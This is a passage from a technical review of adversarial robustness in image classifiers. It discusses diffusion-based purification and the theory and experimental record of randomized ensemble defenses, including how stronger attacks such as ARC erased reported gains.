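They define the compression rate as the size of a small random change after purification divided by its size before. At a rate of 0.23, a change of 8/255 shrinks to about 1.8/255 before it reaches the classifier, and some images are far enough from a decision boundary to withstand that. They measured how large a change the unprotected classifier could withstand on each purified image, and used this with the compression rate to predict the accuracy of three kinds of purifier, all with fixed noise and t* = 0.1.

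| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy under attack | Measured accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random denoising, then fixed | 85.5% | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising only, with no noise added first | 87.2% | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Deterministic denoising | 87.5% | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are good for such a simple account, though they rank only three purifiers. The second row is the hardest to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' view that, in DiffPure, adding noise creates the robustness and removing it takes the robustness away. With the noise fixed, the purifier that skips the first step is the most robust of the three and loses no clean accuracy. Yuezhang and Wei calculate that adding noise shrinks a change only to about 0.90 of its size, so nearly all the compression happens during denoising.

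A diffusion model pulls images towards the kinds of pictures it has learned, so it compresses changes that make an image look unnatural. But Yuezhang and Wei show mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that it largely preserves changes from one natural-looking image to another. An attacker can therefore get a harmful change through the purifier mostly intact if the changed image still looks natural. This may help explain why smooth, large-scale changes were so effective in *TARO*'s test.

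### How much of the prediction held

Gao and colleagues were right that DiffPure's first evaluation was unreliable. They concluded this from their theory and a reading of the evaluation, without running an attack, and DiffPure's measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has since fallen by about 24 points. Their general claim that a purifier protects less as it reproduces its input more faithfully also held in the GDMP experiment, on a measure that counts every image.

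The strict prediction that a perfect denoiser would add no robustness is still untested, because no existing denoiser is perfect in either sense. With real denoisers, roughly 17% to 24% robustness survives on CIFAR-10, though a better attack might reduce it further. This remaining robustness doesn't fit the explanation that robustness comes from errors. The purifier with fixed noise classifies 86% of unmodified images correctly, and its extra correct answers under attack are ones the undefended network almost never gives.

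The evidence supports Gao and colleagues' view of randomness better than their view of preprocessing. The randomness in DiffPure mostly made attacks harder to compute and single attempts less likely to succeed. The denoising gives some protection even without randomness, because it treats an attacked image differently than the undefended classifier would. That protection is much smaller than the 66% of an adversarially trained network. Yuezhang and Wei suggest aiming for this protection directly by building purifiers that strongly compress small changes and keep clean accuracy high, and testing them with the noise fixed.

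## Randomizing over models that fail on different inputs

A diffusion purifier gets some protection from randomness because the best attack on one draw rarely works on another. Gao and colleagues suggest designing defenses around this property by randomly choosing among models or subproblems with different weaknesses, instead of randomly transforming the input to a single network. In theory, such a defense can raise accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy, but the largest gain reported for one was measured with a weak attack, and a later method achieved a smaller gain.

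### Splitting the problem

Gao and colleagues recommend dividing a task into "orthogonal subproblems" and solving each one well. A system that detects spoken keywords could work on separate frequency bands. A vision system could use different sensors, different parts of the image, or several models with different weaknesses. The defense picks one of these options at random for each input, so an attacker has to fool all of them to succeed every time.

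Models that each solve their own subproblem don't need the fine-tuning that teaches a single network to treat all draws alike. If they all label an ordinary photograph correctly, choosing among them at random doesn't reduce clean accuracy. They may still disagree about an attacked photograph, because a change that fools one model needn't fool the others. Gao and colleagues expect this to "decouple robustness and invariance". Their one-dimensional theorem doesn't rule this out, because in its setting the same change is the best attack for every draw.

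The proposal comes without an experiment, and it depends on two demanding conditions. Each subproblem must contain enough information to be solved well, and the attacker must be unable to fool several models with one permitted change. The second condition can fail even if attacks don't transfer between models. Suppose one model receives the left half of an image and another receives the right half. An attack on the left half doesn't transfer to the other model, but an attacker who may alter every pixel by 8/255 can attack both halves of the same image at full strength.

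Splitting by area or by sensor therefore works best against an attacker who can reach only some of the parts. The works Gao and colleagues cite for these two cases concern attackers who tamper with a single patch or source.

### A coin toss between two classifiers

The smallest example has one input x and two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, that both label it correctly. The permitted change δ₁ fools only f₁, the permitted change δ₂ fools only f₂, and no permitted change fools both. The defender can use the same classifier every time or toss a fair coin to pick one for each input.

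| Attacker's change | f₁ alone | f₂ alone | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| δ₁ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| δ₂ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) compares this to matching pennies, in which one player wins if two hidden coins match and the other wins if they don't. The attacker wins only by correctly guessing which classifier the defender will use. If the defender uses f₁ with probability p and f₂ otherwise, the attacker targets the more likely one, and accuracy under attack is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is highest when p = 1/2. If there are M classifiers and no change to the input fools more than one, choosing uniformly at random gives an accuracy under attack of (M − 1)/M.

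The 1/2 holds only for a single attempt, because an attacker who resubmits the altered input will soon succeed.

Whether a single perturbation can fool both classifiers depends on how the attack budget is defined. Suppose x is at the origin of a plane, f₁ is wrong wherever the horizontal coordinate is at least 0.9, and f₂ is wrong wherever the vertical coordinate is at least 0.9. The nearest point that fools both is (0.9, 0.9), at a Euclidean distance of 1.27. An attacker who can move x by a Euclidean distance of up to 1 can fool either classifier but not both, so choosing between them with a fair coin is still right half the time. If the attacker can instead change each coordinate by up to 1, they can reach (0.9, 0.9), and the random choice is always wrong.

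### A deterministic classifier that beats the coin

If there are only two classes, a third classifier can do better in this example than choosing between f₁ and f₂ with a coin flip. Let f₃ give the label y, the true class of x, whenever f₁ or f₂ does. No permitted change makes both wrong, so f₃ is right on every altered version of x and scores 1.

This rule favors class y. For an input of the other class in the same position, f₃ is wrong whenever the attacker fools either classifier, so it scores 0. If such inputs are equally common in both classes, f₃ averages 1/2, the same as the coin. If they are more common in one class, the defender can favor that class and do better than the coin.

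Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes. Let h(x) be the probability that a random classifier answers +1. For each threshold α between 0 and 1, they define a deterministic classifier that answers +1 exactly when h(x) > α. In the cases of practical interest, the random classifier's accuracy under attack is the average of these deterministic classifiers' accuracies over all α, so at least one of them is as accurate under attack as the random classifier.

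The fair coin gives only two distinct threshold rules. One outputs +1 if either classifier does, and the other only if both do. For a defense that adds noise to the input and classifies a single noisy copy, the threshold classifiers are versions of randomized smoothing. The best threshold may not be one half, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an ordinary majority vote does as well as classifying one noisy copy.

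Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example that shows how much a deterministic rule can gain. An attacker may move each of four points in a plane by a distance of 1. Half of the inputs are at (0, 1) and belong to one class. The rest belong to the other class and are split equally among (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2). No straight boundary classifies more than two thirds of the attacked inputs correctly. Two boundaries that reach this limit are 0.8u + 0.6v + 0.45 = 0 and its mirror image, −0.8u + 0.6v + 0.45 = 0, where u and v are the coordinates.

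| Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Best straight boundary | 66.7% |
| Fair coin between the two boundaries | 75% |
| Class of (0, 1) only where both boundaries agree on it | 100% |

The coin beats every straight boundary but does worse than the last rule, whose boundary is a wedge. A defender limited to linear classifiers can't use that rule.

With three classifiers, a majority vote can serve as f₃ for any number of classes. If each permitted change fools only one of the three, a random choice scores 2/3, while the vote scores 1 because the other two are correct. But if the attacker can make any two of them output the same wrong label at once, the random choice scores 1/3 and the vote scores 0.

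### When a random choice helps

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also calculate exactly how much a random choice adds to its members. For each input, take the total probability of the members that the attacker could fool separately, and subtract the largest probability of members that a single change can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap. In the two-classifier example, it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Then

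accuracy under attack of the random choice = average accuracy under attack of its members + average gap.

A random choice therefore beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the best member's accuracy and the average member's accuracy. This holds for any number of classes and any probability distribution over the members, even if there are infinitely many. In an extreme example, the attacker can fool every linear classifier in an infinite family, but each requires a different change, so each classifier scores 0 while a random choice among them scores 1.

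The formula also covers preprocessing defenses that classify an input using a single random draw, because each draw θ defines a classifier F(t_θ(x)) from the network F. If F is strictly invariant, these classifiers are identical, so the gap is zero and the randomness does not help. The gap is also zero in Gao and colleagues' Gaussian model, because the same attack is best against every draw. A noisy classifier in that model therefore never beats the best fixed boundary.

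The gap depends only on whether the draws fail on the same altered inputs. Training that produces high clean accuracy reduces the gap only if it also makes the draws fail together on those inputs, as fine-tuning on transformed images tends to do.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a simple test for two classifiers. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates under attack, and let q be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either of them but not both at once. If

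q > |e₁ − e₂|,

a fair coin is the best choice, with an error rate of (e₁ + e₂ − q)/2. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better classifier. No other weighting can be the only best one.

For M classifiers with error rates e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ … ≤ e_M, they prove that the error rate e of any random choice satisfies

min over k of (e_k / k) ≤ e ≤ e_M.

For example, if two classifiers each make errors on half of the attacked inputs, choosing between them at random gives an error rate between 25% and 50%. A random choice is never worse than its worst member, but an ensemble that averages its members' scores can be. The bounds hold against a white-box attacker for any classifiers, any data and any closed and bounded attack budget.

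### The theorem in favor of randomness

*Randomization matters* reaches a stronger-sounding conclusion. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat attack and defense as a game and prove that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their theorem concerns two classes, and the attacker doesn't randomize. Most importantly, attacking has a price. The attacker's payoff is the classifier's error rate minus λ times the share of inputs moved, where λ is between 0 and 1. (A second version charges for the distance moved.)

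The proof starts with any classifier h₁ and the best attack on it. It then takes h₂, the best classifier for the attacked inputs, and uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise, where α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ. For example, suppose the attacker's penalty λ is 0.3 and α is 0.8. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds 20% of the time, too rarely to justify the penalty, so the attacker doesn't attempt it. An attack that fools only h₁ is still worthwhile, but it succeeds 80% of the time instead of always. The randomized classifier is therefore strictly better than h₁ in this game.

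This reasoning fails if attacks carry no penalty, because the attacker would then also exploit the weaknesses of h₂. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that the game changes without a penalty. With two classes that have bell-shaped distributions, an unpenalized attacker moves every input toward the boundary, and the defender can't improve on the original classifier.

| Result | Classes | Attacker | Compared with | Conclusion |
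|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues, 2020 | Two | Pays for attacks and doesn't randomize | Any one given classifier | Some random mixture is strictly better |
| Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023 | Any number | Attacks for free | The mixture's own members | A coin helps exactly when q > \|e₁ − e₂\| |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, 2023 | Two | Attacks for free | Threshold classifiers built from the mixture | Some deterministic classifier is at least as good |

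The results don't contradict one another because they compare the random classifier with different classifiers. A mixture can beat all its members and still lose to a deterministic classifier made by combining them, as in the four-point example. Pinot and colleagues prove that for every deterministic classifier there is a mixture that beats it, but the mixture depends on the classifier, and their game penalizes attacks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that, for two classes and no such penalty, earlier work proved that an optimal deterministic classifier exists, so no mixture can improve on it.

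The guarantee for deterministic classifiers holds only for two classes. Suppose three equally common images from three different classes are points in a plane, each 1.9 from the other two, and an attacker can move each image by a distance of up to 1. The attacker can move any two of the images to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared point one label, so it can protect at most one image, and its accuracy under attack is at most 1/3. A random classifier can toss a coin between the two possible labels at each shared point and reach 1/2. This can't happen with two classes, because two of any three images have the same label.

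*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) studies such conflicts with graph theory. It gives three conditions the data must meet for randomization to improve on the best deterministic classifier, and constructs several cases where the improvement is large. The result probably matters little for photographs, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn two photographs into the same image only if they differ by at most 16/255 in every color value, and photographs of different things are rarely that similar.

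For image networks, the practical question is therefore which classifiers the defender can train and has enough compute to run. The threshold rules require running every member on every image, whereas a random choice requires running only one.

### How the reported gain disappeared

Pinot and colleagues used their theorem to design a method called boosted adversarial training (BAT). They first train one network adversarially, on attacked images. They then make new attacked images that fool this network and train a second network on them in the ordinary way. The defense uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

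On CIFAR-10, the defense had an accuracy of 0.55 under an attack adapted to it with a budget of 8/255, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.83. The attack ran PGD for 100 steps on the average loss of the two networks, weighted by their probabilities. It computed this average exactly because there were only two possible draws. The theorem doesn't cover this test, however, because the attacker faced no penalty.

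An attack that follows the exact average gradient can still miss a change that would succeed. In the plane example, the gradient for f₁ points right and the gradient for f₂ points up. If they are equally strong, their average points diagonally, and an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 1 ends at (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither classifier. Moving the full distance right or up would have fooled one of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that for linear classifiers this attack is the same as PGD on an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble, which is why it can fail.

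They propose an attack, ARC, that goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each network, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adjusts the current change to the input to cross it. It keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. For binary linear classifiers that all label the input correctly, they prove that ARC finds a change that fools at least one member whenever such a change exists.

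Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own ensembles with BAT, usually choosing the adversarially trained network with a probability of about 0.9. The table gives accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images and network | Adversarial training alone | BAT under averaged PGD | BAT under ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
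| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every row, the ensemble seemed to improve on adversarial training by about 10 to 15 points but was actually worse by about 4 to 5. Giving averaged PGD ten random restarts didn't strengthen the attack, and the ResNet-20 ensemble's accuracy rose slightly, to 63.0%. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the defender did best by always using the adversarially trained network.

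They did not attack Pinot and colleagues' own networks, so the 0.55 has no direct replacement, but simple arithmetic suggests it was too high. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper, the second network in BAT has no robustness of its own. An attacker can therefore attack the adversarially trained network where that works, and the other network everywhere else. If the adversarially trained network withstands attacks on 42% of images, the ensemble's accuracy is at most

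0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The same calculation for the retrained ResNet-20 ensemble, with a probability of 0.9, gives at most 46.5%, far below the 61.1% measured with averaged PGD. An evaluator could have found the problem by running ordinary PGD on each network separately.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also attacked three networks that had been trained to have different weaknesses with a method called DVERGE, an approach close to the one Gao and colleagues propose. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks made against the others but none of those made against itself. A random choice among the three scored 43.4% under averaged PGD and 14.9% under ARC. If no change could fool more than one network, the score would have been at least 66.7%. Changes that fool two or three of the networks must therefore be common, although attacks made against a single network rarely transfer to the others.

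### A smaller gain that survived

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) use their bounds to design a better ensemble. A network with no robustness makes the bounds much worse, so the members should be about equally robust. Their method, BARRE, starts with an adversarially trained network and adds others one at a time. It trains each new network on attacks against the whole ensemble, including the new network, and adjusts the probability of choosing each network as it goes.

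The table compares ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under a version of ARC. MRBoost is an earlier method that runs all the networks and averages their scores, so it is deterministic.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 81.0% | 48.7% | 1 |
| Random choice among four trained independently | 81.0% | 51.4% | 1 |
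| BARRE, random choice among four | 83.5% | 52.1% | 1 |
| MRBoost, average of four | 85.1% | 52.2% | 4 |

Here randomization involves no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. With ResNet-18, BARRE is 2.5 points more accurate than the single network without an attack and 3.4 points more accurate under attack. Just choosing at random among four networks trained from different starting points accounts for 2.7 of those 3.4 points. With five smaller ResNet-20 networks, the gains are 3.1 and 5.4 points.

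The deterministic ensemble is about as accurate under attack as the random choice and slightly more accurate without an attack, but it needs four times as much computation. In this comparison, the random choice therefore saves computing time but adds no robustness beyond what a deterministic defense provides. Nearly all the robustness in every row comes from adversarial training.

The gain is also far below the theoretical limit. If all four networks had the first one's error rate of 51.3%, the lower bound on the ensemble's error would be 12.8%, so its accuracy under attack could be as high as 87%. Dbouk and Shanbhag explain that it is very hard to train networks that fail on different changes to an input because attacks transfer between networks.

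Better attacks may reduce the 52.1% further. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) identifies two properties that an attack on a random ensemble should have, effectiveness and maximality, and shows that no existing attack had both. The paper proposes the lattice climber attack, which has guarantees for linear classifiers with two classes.
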